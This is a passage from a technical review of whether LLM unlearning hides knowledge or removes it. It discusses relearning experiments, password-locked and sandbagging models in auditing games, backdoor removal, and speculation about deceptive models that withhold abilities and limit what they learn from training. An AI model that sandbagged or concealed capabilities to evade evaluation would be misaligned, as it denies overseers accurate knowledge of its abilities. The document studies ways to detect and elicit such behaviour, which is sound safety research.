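3. The unlearned model no longer starts the usual sentence, so it doesn't reach the point where the name would come next.
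4. Retraining on names of other authors makes the template likely again.
5. The model now starts the sentence, and the name follows.

To measure the imbalance, they compare the model's average loss on the two kinds of token, where the loss on a token is the negative logarithm of its probability:

loss ratio = average loss on template tokens ÷ average loss on keyword tokens

If a model typically gave template tokens a probability of 1 in 1,000 and name tokens 1 in 10, the ratio would be 3. A ratio near 1 means unlearning has suppressed both about equally. In the experiment, the ratio rose steadily during unlearning and fell during retraining on same-form data, as the account predicts.

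A more direct test involved no retraining, so the weights did not change and no general repair could have taken place. The researchers asked an unlearned model for an author's name and supplied the start of the answer, up to the word "is", using words that only restated the question. The model then gave the correct name about 90% of the time, however long the unlearning had lasted. By Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, the model had this knowledge all along, since a prompt that did not supply the answer could elicit it.

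The team also compared the datasets' effects inside the unlearned model. For each dataset, they averaged the activations at the last token of each example and, separately, the gradients, which are the directions in which training would move the weights. On both measures, the same-form data was much closer to the forgotten questions than the same-people data. Training on other authors' names therefore moved the weights in much the same direction as training on the forgotten names would have.

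### Paraphrasing the forget set

If uniform wording causes the problem, varied wording should reduce it. The team used GPT-4o to rewrite each name question in a different style before unlearning. For example, the question about a geology writer from Karachi became a chatty remark about the writer's birth that ended "do you happen to know their name?" In the examples they give, the answers did not change. The similarity between the same-form retraining data and the forget-set questions fell from 0.4513 to 0.2241.

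With the rewritten questions, the loss ratio settled near 1 during unlearning. After 50 steps of unlearning, retraining on the same-form data no longer brought back any names. Supplying the start of the answer produced 30% of the names after 25 steps and none after that.

Paraphrasing also did less harm to other knowledge, because the model needed fewer steps to forget. Its average score on three measures was 0.31 for the authors it was meant to remember, compared with 0.16 after unlearning with the original questions. Its score on general world facts hardly changed. Paraphrases from Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model than GPT-4o, gave nearly the same protection.

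This is the strongest support for the template account, because the researchers changed the wording and the recovery changed with it. It does not establish that the names are gone, because paraphrasing altered both the unlearning and how closely the retraining data resembled the forget set. The resemblance fell to about the level of the questions about the same people, which had never led to recovery. A harder test would retrain the model on questions about other authors in the new, varied styles. The failure of the supplied opening is better evidence of deeper forgetting, but that test also used only one phrasing.

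### Knowledge from pretraining

Models learn the TOFU data through fine-tuning, and its wording is unusually uniform, so the template effect could be specific to that benchmark. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* includes two smaller experiments on knowledge that models had from pretraining.

The first used ten questions about Harry Potter, such as "What is the Invisibility Cloak?", whose answers Llama-2-7B had unlearned by gradient ascent. Training on text about Harry Potter had little effect, although the text wholly or partly answered five of the questions. Training on questions of the same form about Sherlock Holmes, *Star Wars* and other fiction had a strong effect, sometimes raising the quality of the answers above the original model's, as judged by GPT-4o. The comparison with the original model calls for caution because Llama-2-7B is not a chat model, and practice at answering questions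 may have improved its replies in general. The team doesn't report giving the original model the same practice.

The second experiment was designed to separate the effect of the forgotten text's form from that of the test's form. The forgotten text was a passage from a review of enzymes that regulate blood pressure, and the test consisted of questions about it. One retraining set copied the passage's sentences but replaced the key terms with nonsense. The other copied the form of the test questions, also with nonsense content. Retraining on the imitation passage restored almost everything after about 24 steps, while retraining on the imitation questions restored much less.

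Practice with the test format can't explain this recovery, because the dataset that offered such practice led to less recovery. The experiment is less convincing as evidence that topic is irrelevant, because the altered passage still named one of the enzymes and kept some phrases about where the body produces it.

Studies without retraining also suggest that unlearning depends on how the knowledge is expressed. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) describes a "form-dependent bias", in which a model trained to forget knowledge in one form keeps most of it in others. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that models made many errors on the questions used for unlearning but far fewer on a separate set that reworded the same claims. Forgetting was also stronger for true/false questions than for multiple-choice ones. Recovery can also depend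 on form. Hu and colleagues found that a model unlearned with RMU easily regained its performance on multiple-choice questions, but they could not get it to complete sentences on the same material.

### How one dataset pulls on another

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, May 2026) offers a mathematical theory that could cover both topic and form. The paper is mainly about why safety training comes undone, but it also applies the theory to unlearning.

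Let S be the probability that a model's reply leaves out the forgotten knowledge. In the simplest case, a reply of one token, the model's output distribution π is a mixture:

π = S q⁺ + (1 − S) q⁻

Here q⁺ is the distribution over replies without the knowledge, and q⁻ is the distribution over replies that contain it. Unlearning can push S close to 1 while leaving q⁻ unchanged. The model then rarely gives replies containing the knowledge, but those it does give are as accurate as before. The supplied openings in the TOFU experiment seem to have produced such replies.

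Further training changes S in two ways. The first, which Huang and colleagues call the driving force, comes from the new data. In simplified form, its contribution is proportional to

S(1 − S) · (q⁺ − q⁻)ᵀ K p

where p is the distribution of next tokens in the training data and K, the kernel, measures how far training on one text moves the model's predictions on another. If the data is more strongly coupled to q⁻ than to q⁺, the product is negative, S falls and the knowledge returns. The data need not contain any of the forgotten text.

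Huang and colleagues illustrate this with text on a related topic, but the formula has no term specific to topic. The Yonsei team's comparison of gradients is close to an estimate of this coupling, and in their experiment the coupling was stronger for shared wording. Shared topic may have produced the coupling in the WMDP test with German text.

The second influence, the rebound force, comes from the model's own current outputs and tends to reverse earlier fine-tuning even when the new data is unrelated to it. It should be stronger when the earlier fine-tuning used narrow, repetitive data. To test this, Huang and colleagues trained two models to refuse harmful requests, using four sets of replies that ranged from a single stock sentence to answers in ten different styles. They then trained the models on ordinary instructions. The models trained on more uniform replies lost their safety faster,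 even though all started at the same level. This parallels the paraphrasing result, although the experiment concerned refusals, not forgotten facts.

Rebound could also explain why neutral data might undo unlearning without sharing a topic, a template or a lock with the missing material. Something similar may have happened in Doshi and Stickland's web-text experiments, where no obvious template links the training data to the test.

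Huang and colleagues present the theory only as a candidate explanation for recovery after unlearning, and they ran no unlearning experiments. They could not measure the two forces directly in models of this size, so their evidence is that behaviour moved in the predicted directions. The derivation assumes that the pattern of coupling stays fairly stable during fine-tuning. They exclude knowledge from pretraining and methods, such as RMU, that alter activations. This rules out most of the results on WMDP and MMLU, so the theory could apply mainly to TOFU, the memorised passages and the lists of names.

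### What a template would and would not share

A lock on wording still counts as suppression. The ten authors' names survived unlearning, and the control shows that retraining did not supply them, so the experiment supports suppression about as clearly as any in this field. If each author counts as a subject, the result also fits the definition of a shared lock, because restoring one sentence pattern let the model produce most of the names again.

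However, the names share a sentence pattern that the benchmark's makers happened to use for all of them, which is much narrower than a general mechanism for withholding knowledge. It doesn't even cover everything the model had unlearned about one person, since relearning an author's birthplace and awards did not bring back the name. The shared part largely disappeared when the forget set was written differently.

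This makes cross-subject recovery harder to interpret when the subjects use the same format. If a model regains biology after training on history, and both consist of four-option questions, the shared format could explain the recovery. Deeb and Roger's experiments partly avoid this problem, because a template suppressed in their plain statements would not match their multiple-choice retraining data. But at every stage, the facts they retrained on had the same form as the facts they tested. The recovery that Greenblatt and colleagues found between programming and mathematics is harder to attribute to a template, because the two kinds of answer look so different.

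A direct test would suppress two subjects in different formats, such as history in multiple-choice questions and biology in prose, and then retrain the model on history. A second run would use the same format for both subjects. If biology returned only in the second run, the suppression would be tied to the format. If it returned equally in both runs, the suppression would have to be more general than any one format.

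## Does recovery across subjects point to one lock or to several?

One shared lock would make recovery spread across subjects, but separate locks could too, and nobody has yet run all the controls needed to tell them apart on the same model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, offers the most direct comparison. A model trained to underperform on a broad range of tasks regained ability on several of them after training on one example from one task. A model trained to underperform on only one kind of task regained almost none of its hidden ability when trained on examples of other tasks. Recovery seems to spread further when the trainers applied the suppression more broadly.

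### Four explanations

Suppose a model withholds both history and biology, its weights still contain both, and training on history restores biology. One explanation is a shared lock, a single mechanism that suppresses both subjects. A second is that each subject has its own lock, but the two are so similar that the same update weakens both. A third is that the locks are fragile. They may have nothing in common, but almost any change to the weights breaks them, including the changes made by training on history.

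The remaining possibility is that training on good history answers strengthens a tendency to answer correctly in every subject, and that this tendency outweighs whatever was suppressing the model's ability in biology. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest something like this when they attribute the spread to the salience of correct answers.

These explanations can overlap, since a shared lock may also be fragile. The difference between them matters when testing a model for dangerous abilities. If one lock covers every subject, training the model on a harmless subject should reveal its dangerous abilities too. If the locks are separate but similar, the same training could leave abilities in a sufficiently different subject hidden, and the examiner would wrongly conclude that the model lacks them.

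### What one training step does

A short calculation shows how training on one subject can improve another. Let θ be the model's weights, and let L_H and L_B be its losses on correct history and biology answers. The gradient of a loss, written g, lists how fast that loss rises as each weight increases. A training step on history moves the weights a little way against the history gradient, to θ − ηg_H, where η is the learning rate. If the step is small, the biology loss changes by approximately

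L_B(θ − ηg_H) − L_B(θ) ≈ −η g_H · g_B

The dot product g_H · g_B multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, the step on history also lowers the biology loss, although it used no biology data. Swapping the subjects leaves the product unchanged, so a small step on biology from the same starting point would lower the history loss by the same amount.

A positive product does not mean there is one lock. As an invented example, let h and b be the strengths of a history lock and a biology lock, stored in different weights. Each mainly blocks its own subject but also interferes a little with the other:

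L_H = h + 0.3b

L_B = 0.3h + b

The history gradient is (1, 0.3), the biology gradient is (0.3, 1), and their dot product is 0.6. If there were instead only one lock, of strength s, and both losses equaled 0.77s, both gradients would be 0.77 and their product would be 0.59. One step on history would therefore help biology almost equally in the two cases.

Longer training could help show whether there is one lock or several. If h and b both start at 1, training on history weakens the history lock about three times as fast as the biology lock. When h reaches zero, b is still 0.7, and the biology loss has fallen only from 1.3 to 0.7. With a single lock, biology would recover fully as soon as history did. Incomplete recovery in biology after nearly full recovery in history therefore suggests more than one lock, unless the training also damaged the model's knowledge of biology. Greenblatt and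 colleagues' MMLU results looked somewhat like this, since training on some subject groups unlocked the other subjects less completely than training on a mixed sample did.

In a real model, the dot product covers billions of weights, many of which may have nothing to do with a lock. Weights that handle the four-option format, a recurring sentence template or general question-answering skill can make the product positive. Contributions can also cancel. Training on history might weaken a shared lock but also disturb biology facts stored elsewhere, leaving the product near zero even though there is only one lock.

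### Reading a recovery table

Cross-subject results are most informative in a table with a row for each training subject and a column for each tested subject. The figures below are invented and describe a model that scored 70% on all three subjects before suppression and 30% afterward.

| Trained on | History score | Biology score | Programming score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 30% | 30% |
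| History | 70% | 62% | 34% |
| Biology | 61% | 70% | 33% |
| Programming | 35% | 34% | 70% |

The three scores of 70% show only that the model recovers each subject when it trains on that subject directly. The other scores show how much training on one subject restores another. Training on history regains 32 of the 40 points lost in biology, and training on biology regains nearly as much in history. Neither regains more than four points in programming.

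If one lock covered all three subjects, every score in the last three rows should be close to 70%. Instead, history and biology seem to share something in the invented model that programming largely lacks. That could be a lock on those two subjects, a pair of similar locks, or a shared question format. Fragile locks fit the table poorly, because if the locks were fragile, training on history should have broken the programming lock too. A pull toward correct answers in every subject also fits poorly, although a weaker pull limited to factual questions would fit.

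A table with 70% in every cell would be harder to interpret, because one lock, fragile locks and a general pull toward correct answers all predict it, and very similar locks could produce nearly the same result. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment has to change something other than the subject. The next table shows what each explanation predicts for biology under three such changes.

| What explains the spread | Train on wrong history answers | Add random noise to the weights | Train on right history answers, after locking the subjects in separate runs |
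|---|---|---|---|
| One shared lock | Little recovery | Little recovery | Less than after joint locking |
| Similar locks | Little recovery | Little recovery | Depends on how alike the locks are |
| Fragile locks | Strong recovery | Some recovery | Strong recovery |
| Pull toward correct answers | Little recovery | Little recovery | Strong recovery |

If fine-tuning on wrong answers in other subjects restores a model's biology ability as well as fine-tuning on right answers does, the locks are probably fragile. Greenblatt and colleagues tried wrong answers only within single tasks.

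The wrong answers should be no better than those the locked model already gives. In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026), researchers trained models to sandbag (perform below their true ability, usually on a test) on mathematics, science and programming problems, then fine-tuned them on the work of less able models. This restored nearly full performance when the less able model was only moderately weaker. Its answers were often worse than the sandbagging model's best, but they were honest attempts. Using such answers as "wrong" ones could make a lock seem easier to break than it is.

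Locking each subject in a separate training run, preferably by a different method, makes the locks less likely to share a mechanism. Giving each subject its own password in a single run doesn't achieve this. Even with separate runs, the second may extend the first lock instead of creating a new one. Le and colleagues compared separately trained locks, but they transferred an edit to the activations from one model to another instead of fine-tuning, and the edit worked only partly.

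If the separate runs end up producing the same lock, none of these controls cleanly distinguishes one shared lock from a general pull toward correct answers. A further test would train the model on good history answers mixed with poor biology answers. If a general pull explains the spread, the model should learn from the poor answers to improve only in history, and biology should stay suppressed without slowing history's recovery much. If there is one shared lock, the two kinds of answer would push it in opposite directions, so history should recover more slowly until the model learns to treat the subjects differently.

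### What random noise can rule out

Adding noise to a model's weights seems an obvious test for fragile locks because it changes the weights without teaching the model anything. Le and colleagues did this to eleven password-locked models and recovered only 0 to 3% of the accuracy lost without the password, so those locks were not fragile enough for just any change to the weights to break them.

They could still be fragile under training. To first order, adding noise ε changes the biology loss by g_B · ε, which averages zero for random noise. Any single random direction is also almost perpendicular to the biology gradient g_B. With 7 billion weights, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1 in 84,000. A training update of the same size can be much better aligned with the gradient, even if the training data has nothing to do with biology. Larger noise has effects beyond the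 first-order term, but it also damages the model in other ways.

This may explain why a lock can withstand noise but not ordinary fine-tuning. Finke and colleagues' password-locked Qwen model lost nearly all its suppression after training on unrelated chat responses. If noise fails to unlock a model, that is therefore only weak evidence that its lock isn't fragile, and training on wrong answers is the stronger test.

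A gain from noise does not prove there is a lock either. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* tested noise on two models trained to underperform. For each task, the paper divided the best accuracy at any noise level by the accuracy without noise. This ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where the models were underperforming and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. Choosing the best of several noise levels raises both averages, and the difference between them was too inconsistent to identify the suppressed tasks. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that a method based on random weight changes also improved OLMo3-7B Base, whose public training data and code show no explicit training to underperform.

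Fragility also depends on how the model learned the behaviour. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* (2026) describes attempts to remove backdoors, which are behaviours that a model shows only in response to a particular cue. One method, "pirate training", was fine-tuning on ordinary chat answers written in the style of a pirate. It completely removed the backdoor from a 70-billion-weight Llama model and mostly removed it from an 8-billion-weight one. Another 8-billion-weight Llama, which learned its backdoor through a different training recipe, kept it even when the researchers retrained all the weights with very large steps. We therefore can't assume that locks are generally fragile or generally sturdy, so each new model needs its own control.

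### Hiding birthdays person by person

Deeb and Roger built a model to see whether their retraining test still worked when a model hid only particular facts, such as certain people's birthdays rather than all birthdays. They expected selective hiding to be harder to undo, because training on one person's birthday might not restore another's.

They first froze the later half of the model's layers and trained the earlier half on their random birthdays until the model got 98% of them right. Then they froze the earlier half and applied gradient difference to the later half. The weights that had learned the birthdays could not change during unlearning, so the information must have survived.

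The retain set contained the birthdays of other invented people. Both sets used the same kinds of names and the same wording, so the model could succeed only by learning whose birthdays to withhold. After training, it scored 35% on the hidden birthdays and 82% on the others. When the researchers retrained it on some of the hidden birthdays, its accuracy on the rest quickly rose to 83%.

This recovery appears to favour several locks that fail together, since the model had to treat people individually. But a single lock could also explain it. The model might have recognised each person on its list and then used the same mechanism to give a wrong year in every case, so retraining would need to disable only that mechanism. A general shift toward correct answers would also produce the same scores.

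The locks may also simply be fragile, since the experiment had no run with noise or wrong birthdays to rule this out. Hiding the birthdays took many attempts and an extensive search over training settings, but recovering them did not, which is what one would expect if the hiding was easy to disrupt. The hiding may also have affected more people than intended. If accuracy on the retain set also started near 98%, the model lost about 16 percentage points on people whose birthdays it was supposed to keep.

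Deeb and Roger are cautious about applying the result to more natural cases. They also warn that if a method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, such as a different layer, retraining on some facts might not recover the others even though the weights still held them. Their own experiment did not test this, because they hid only one kind of fact and did so in the same half of the network.

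### A broad lock and a narrow one

The two underperforming models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* provide an approximate comparison between general and subject-specific suppression. Both began as the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and learned to imitate an 8-billion-parameter version unless the prompt contained a password.

The first, called Cedar, learned to underperform on school mathematics, general chat and educational web text. Its training included none of the tasks in the audit, yet it underperformed on many of them. The other, Oak, trained on imitations of capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model uses software tools to break into a practice system and find a hidden string. Oak underperformed only on that kind of task.

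After the audit, the researchers fine-tuned each model on one successful example of a task and tested it on the others. One graduate-level science example raised Cedar's accuracy by 17 percentage points on capture-the-flag exercises and by 41 points on tic-tac-toe. Examples from the other tasks, except tic-tac-toe, also led to strong recovery across tasks. For Oak, an example from a set of reasoning puzzles raised accuracy on similar puzzles by 7 points but did not change accuracy on capture-the-flag.

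Cedar's results are roughly what one shared lock would produce. The suppression had already spread to tasks outside Cedar's training, so it was probably general before any recovery. A pull toward correct answers would explain the results equally well, and the researchers did not test wrong answers or lock the tasks in separate runs.

Oak's results are evidence against a fragile lock in that model, since repeated training on other tasks left the suppression in place. They don't show that two suppressed subjects can have separate locks, because Oak had only one suppressed subject. Oak already attempted the training tasks properly, so there was no lock on them for the training to weaken. A more direct test would give one model two narrow locks, perhaps on capture-the-flag and graduate-level science, and train it on one of those subjects.

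The tic-tac-toe result also shows the limits of the gradient calculation, which predicts that the first small step on either of two tasks will help the other equally. Training on science greatly improved Cedar's tic-tac-toe, but training on tic-tac-toe did little for science. This is probably because the opponent always responded the same way, so the model could win by memorising one sequence of moves. Once it had done so, the training loss would have been close to zero, and further training would hardly have changed the weights.

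### Honest models improve too

Cross-subject gains are harder to interpret because the auditors also found them in a model that was not suppressed. In their reference model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama with no lock, one programming example raised the score on a group of reasoning puzzles by 10 percentage points, as much as an example puzzle did. The auditors concluded that they could not identify a sandbagging model from improvement across tasks.

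Training directly on a task had a similar problem. One model that was not sandbagging gained 10 points on graduate-level science from a single example, which reinforced the auditors' mistaken suspicion. They classified one of the five models correctly before they could use training, and two with it. This was partly due to lack of time, since they never trained Oak on capture-the-flag during the audit. In a later run, training on one example raised its score by about 35 points.

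Even that gain overstates how much ability the lock was hiding. Supplying the password raised Oak's capture-the-flag score by only 13 points, so well over half of the improvement came from something other than removing the lock. Training may have taught the model to use the tools better, or brought out ability that the original model rarely showed.

The control that Finke and colleagues ran, giving an unlocked model the same training, allows a correction:

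recovery due to unlocking = gain of the locked model − gain of the unlocked model

Suppose a locked model gains 17 points in biology from training on history, and its unlocked counterpart gains 10. Only seven of the 17 points are then evidence of unlocking. The comparison works best when both models start from the same weights. The 10-point gain in the audit came from a smaller model on a different task, so it can't simply be subtracted from Cedar's gains. The subtraction also fails when the unlocked model already scores near the maximum and has little room to improve.

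*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* recommends fine-tuning on the tested task to remove possible sandbagging, because this can be done without knowing why a model improved. A gain in one subject after training on another isn't enough to tell whether the two share a lock, because that depends on why the model improved.

### When nothing comes back

If training a model on history does not improve its biology performance, the biology knowledge may be gone, or a separate lock may be holding it back. Oak is a clear case of a separate cause. Training on other tasks did not improve its capture-the-flag performance, but its password and a single capture-the-flag example both revealed that it still had the ability. Testing only for transfer between tasks would have missed this.

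Too little training can also produce a null result. The biology loss may fall before the correct option becomes more likely than the wrong one, and accuracy stays flat until then. Le and colleagues saw accuracy stay flat and then jump in this way when they gradually edited a locked model's activations. Reporting the loss or the probability of the correct answer alongside accuracy would show whether training had begun to weaken the lock.

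Some suppression survives even direct training on the missing subject. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) introduced a stronger version of the password-locked model using circuit breaking, a training method that changes a model's internal activations in chosen circumstances. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) explains that an ordinary password lock trains only the model's output, whereas circuit breaking also trains the internal representations to differ when the password is absent.

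In *The Elicitation Game*, good prompts recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions for both kinds of model. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked against the circuit-broken model. The paper's main findings compare recovery methods and don't cover whether training on one subject restores the hidden ability in another.

Le and colleagues built their own circuit-broken model and found it harder to unlock. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the accuracy lost on multiple-choice questions, whereas it had almost completely undone their ordinary password locks. Yet the model still had the ability. With the password, it performed almost as well as the original, and removing the added circuit-breaking weights turned it back into an ordinary locked model. The difference from *The Elicitation Game* may come from the tasks or from how strongly each group trained the circuit breaking.

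If an ability does not recover, it may have been erased, it may be behind a separate lock, the shared lock may be hard to remove, or the model may have had too little fine-tuning. In a password-locked model, we can rule out erasure if the password restores the ability. Unlearned models have no password, so we can't run this test on them.

### Models that hide on purpose

In *Password-locked models*, a 2023 forum post, Fabien Roger expected fine-tuning on good answers to remove a password lock very quickly, and thought that unlocking one task might also unlock another. He added that this "might not be the case for deceptive models", meaning models that withhold an ability to pursue their own aims. The post's experiments used reinforcement learning on small models and did not test transfer between tasks.

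Later results from Greenblatt and colleagues, and those for Cedar, support the part about password-locked models. The part about deceptive models remains untested, because researchers had trained or instructed all the models in these studies to withhold their abilities. If that part is right, a shared lock might not lead to recovery across subjects. A deceptive model could withhold its abilities in every subject for the same reason, which would make that reason a shared lock. If it could also limit what it learned from training on history, as Roger and Greenblatt suggested, its ability in biology would stay hidden, and the result would wrongly suggest separate locks.

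*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* demonstrates a simpler version of this. Its models could perform well during training and still sandbag afterward if they could tell training from real use. The main results concern recovery on the tasks the models trained on, so they do not show whether a model would likewise treat two subjects differently.

The closest test of transfer between tasks is in *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning*, a 2026 forum post. The researchers instructed gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to fail at olympiad mathematics and do its best on everything else. They gave the instruction in the system prompt, the text that tells a model how to behave throughout a conversation. They then fine-tuned the model on programming solutions or pirate-style chat, neither of which it had been withholding.

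Either kind of data restored a substantial part of the missing mathematical ability when the instruction was present during both training and testing, but not when it appeared only in the test. The researchers then restored the ability by training on programming problems whose prompts asked for subtly incorrect code, paired with honest solutions that ignored the request. A control using solutions that ignored a request for pirate-style comments worked too, which ruled out a learned aversion to sandbagging as the explanation.

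Both treatments made the model less likely to follow its system prompt, including harmless instructions such as saying "cat" three times. The instruction to fail at mathematics was also in the system prompt, so the training weakened the suppression by damaging the model's general ability to follow instructions there. The recovery of mathematics after training on programming data therefore did not mean that the two subjects shared a lock.

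The result would not apply to a model that withheld answers without being told to. The researchers would have preferred to test models with sandbagging trained into their weights, but they had trouble making any that kept sandbagging after pirate training.

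## Is there a shared component inside the network?

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, taught a language model facts about 100,000 invented people and trained it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. But when they retrained the model from that point on half of the original questions, it could answer nearly all of the other half. The same retraining still restored accuracy to 96% when applied at the end of training on the new people, tens of thousands of steps later.

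Studies of the network's internals partly support the idea of a shared suppression mechanism. In one kind of accidental forgetting, the same shift hides all the old facts, and reversing it restores them. Removing a single direction at each layer also fully reversed one method of deliberate unlearning, but only partly reversed other methods.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply stored knowledge to a task. They found that the first 150 steps of training on the new people changed the weights in nearly the same space as the original question training had, which suggests that those steps were undoing its effects. Later steps changed them in a largely different space, especially in the lowest layers. When they froze the lowest layers during the new training, the model ended at 44% accuracy instead of 11%. These results suggest that the old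 questions depended on something in common, but they don't explain how one change could hide so many answers.

### Hidden states and directions

A hidden state is the list of activations that a model has at one layer for one token. In a model with 7 billion weights, the list has several thousand numbers, so we can treat it as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. A direction in that space is a list v of the same size, scaled to length 1. The dot product h · v measures how far the hidden state h extends along v, and the following edit removes that part while leaving the rest alone:

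h → h − (h · v) v

Suppose the last hidden state has three numbers, which serve as the scores for the answers Paris, Rome and Boston. One fact produces (3, 1, 0), so the model answers Paris. Another produces (1, 3, 0), so it answers Rome. If training adds (0, 0, 5) to both, the model answers Boston each time. But Paris still scores higher than Rome for the first fact, and lower for the second, so setting the third number back to zero restores both answers.

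That added vector would be a shared suppression mechanism. If each fact had its own mechanism, training would disturb each fact differently, and no single correction would repair both.

### Forgetting that reverses itself

*When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) found a shift of this kind in a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The researchers trained it on biographies of invented people in two groups, A and B, of 2,000 each. Every person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. For each attribute, the researchers randomly split the possible answers into two halves, one for group A and the other for group B.

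Once the model knew all of these facts, they fine-tuned it on 500 new people and never showed it A or B again. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both groups declined slowly. When the answers came only from B's half, recall of B hardly changed at first, but recall of A went through three phases:

- **Collapse.** Within about 50 steps, recall of A fell to 12%, before the model had learned most of the new facts.
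- **Recovery.** As the model learned the new facts, part of A came back, although the training data contained nothing about A.
- **Erosion.** Recall of A then declined slowly, to 29% after 1,200 steps.

Even at the lowest point of the collapse, the correct answer ranked first among the answers in A's half for 86% of A's facts. The model had retained most of the links between people and their answers, but answers from the other half now scored higher.

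### One update moves every old fact

To explain the three phases, Palit and colleagues built a much simpler network called an associative memory. It stores each fact as a pair, with a key for the subject of the question and a value for the answer. Each key has a common part and a part of its own:

k_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) e_i

Here μ is a direction that all keys share, e_i is a random direction specific to fact i, and α sets how much of the key is shared. In a language model, the shared part might come from wording that all questions about employers have in common. A weight matrix, W₁, turns the key into a hidden state, h_i = W₁k_i. The network then normalizes the hidden state, rescaling it to a fixed length, and a second matrix turns the result into probabilities for the possible answers.

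When the network trains on a new fact b, the change in W₁ also moves the hidden state of an old fact a, to the extent that their keys overlap. With n new facts, the old hidden state moves at the rate

dh_a/dt = −(1/n) Σ_b (k_b · k_a) δ_b

where δ_b is the gradient of the new fact's loss with respect to its hidden state. In a space with many dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular, so the specific parts of two keys contribute little to their dot product. The overlap is close to α for every pair, which gives

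dh_a/dt ≈ −α δ̄

where δ̄ is the average of the new facts' gradients. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact a is. All the old hidden states therefore move together, in the same direction and at the same speed, as the two facts did in the invented example.

The movement is large only if the new facts' gradients point in similar directions. At first, the network splits its probability for the new people's answers across both halves of the answer set. If all the correct answers are in the second half, training on each new fact moves probability toward that half. The common shift has the same effect on the facts in A, whose answers are in the first half and so lose probability. B's answers are in the second half, so the shift does them little harm. If the new answers come from both halves, most of the effect cancels out and there is no collapse.

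In simulations with α = 0.5 and 128 facts in each group, accuracy on A fell to 17%, but for 93% of A's facts, the correct answer still ranked first within their own half. The approximate equation matched the true movement of the old hidden states to within 16% until the end of the collapse.

### How normalization reverses the shift

Normalization fixes the total length of each hidden state, so a larger common shift makes the part specific to each fact smaller. Early in training, this reduces the loss because the fact-specific parts for the new facts still point to wrong answers. Once those parts point to the right answers, the shift weakens their effect, and training starts to shrink it.

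Let s be the length of the common shift and σ the length of the specific part of a new fact's hidden state, and assume for simplicity that both are the same for every new fact. Palit and colleagues derive

ds/dt = α√d · σ(σγ_shared − sγ_own) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

where d is the number of dimensions. The quantity γ_shared measures how much more the shared direction favors the correct new answers than the answers the network currently predicts, and γ_own measures the same for the specific parts. The factors outside the brackets are all positive, so the brackets determine whether the shift grows or shrinks.

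At the start, γ_shared is positive and γ_own is negative, so both terms make the shift grow. The shared direction can move probability from one half of the answers to the other, but it can't raise the probability of the right answer over the others in that half. Once the network's predictions are in the correct half, γ_shared drops to nearly zero. When the network has learned the individual new facts, γ_own becomes positive and the shift starts to shrink. For example, with σ = 1, s = 2 and γ_shared = 0.1, the value in brackets is 2.1 when γ_own is −1 and −1.9 when γ_own is 1.

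Without normalization, the equation reduces to ds/dt = αγ_shared, which has no term to reverse the shift. In those simulations, A collapsed and never recovered.

The equations also explain why recovery comes late. Each new fact's own gradient affects that fact's hidden state with a weight of 1/n, while the part common to all the facts affects every hidden state with a weight of α. With n = 128 new facts and α = 0.5, the common part has 64 times the weight. The network therefore first learns what the new facts have in common, which hides A, and takes much longer to learn the individual facts, which brings A back.

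### What survives and what wears away

During the collapse, the differences between A's hidden states barely changed. The output weights that turn those states into A's answers changed by only about 5%, and by about 10% by the end of training, compared with more than 60% for the other half of the answers. To test whether the facts had survived, Palit and colleagues removed only the part of the change in W₁ that acted on the shared direction μ. This raised accuracy on A from its low of 17% to 100%.

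After about 1,000 steps, the same edit gave 91%, compared with 55% without it. The remaining 9 points are lasting damage. The specific parts of two keys are nearly but not exactly perpendicular, so each old fact drifts slightly toward the answers of new facts with similar keys. The equation for this drift has no term that depends on how far a fact has already moved, so nothing pulls the fact back, and the drift slows only when the new facts stop producing errors. Blocking the common shift throughout training prevented the collapse, but after 5,000 steps accuracy on A was no better with the block (45%) than without it (51%).

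In another simulation, which resembles a cross-subject test, the researchers mixed 16 of the 128 old facts into the new training data and measured accuracy on the rest. Their lowest accuracy during training rose from 17% to 50%, but final accuracy rose only from 54% to 62%. Training on some hidden facts therefore restored access to others by counteracting the shift they shared, but did little to repair the damage specific to each fact.

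Mixing in a single old fact had almost no effect, because the network soon learned to answer it through that fact's own key, and training on it then no longer countered the shift. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, one repeated demonstration was often enough to unlock a password-locked model. The password lock may work differently, although the simulated network is too small for a close comparison.

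### Subtracting the shift in a transformer

In the transformer, Palit and colleagues calculated how training had changed the answer scores for A's facts, averaged this change over all facts about the same attribute, and subtracted the average. This removed the collapse and left only the slow erosion. When they instead kept the average change and removed everything specific to each fact, the collapse and recovery remained, though the collapse was shallower. In a second transformer, which also had the feed-forward layers found in ordinary language models, subtracting the average raised accuracy at the lowest point from 53% to 99%.

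This is strong evidence for a shared component in these models, because the researchers removed the component itself and the facts came back. The shift was one direction in the hidden states, but many weights throughout the network contributed to it. To find which ones, the researchers restored one group of weights at a time to its earlier values. Attention moves information between tokens in a transformer. Some of its weights determine which tokens the information comes from, and others determine what information is passed on. In the first transformer, the weights that determine what is passed on produced 84% of the shift. In the second, those weights and the feed-forward layers each produced about half.

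### A pretrained language model

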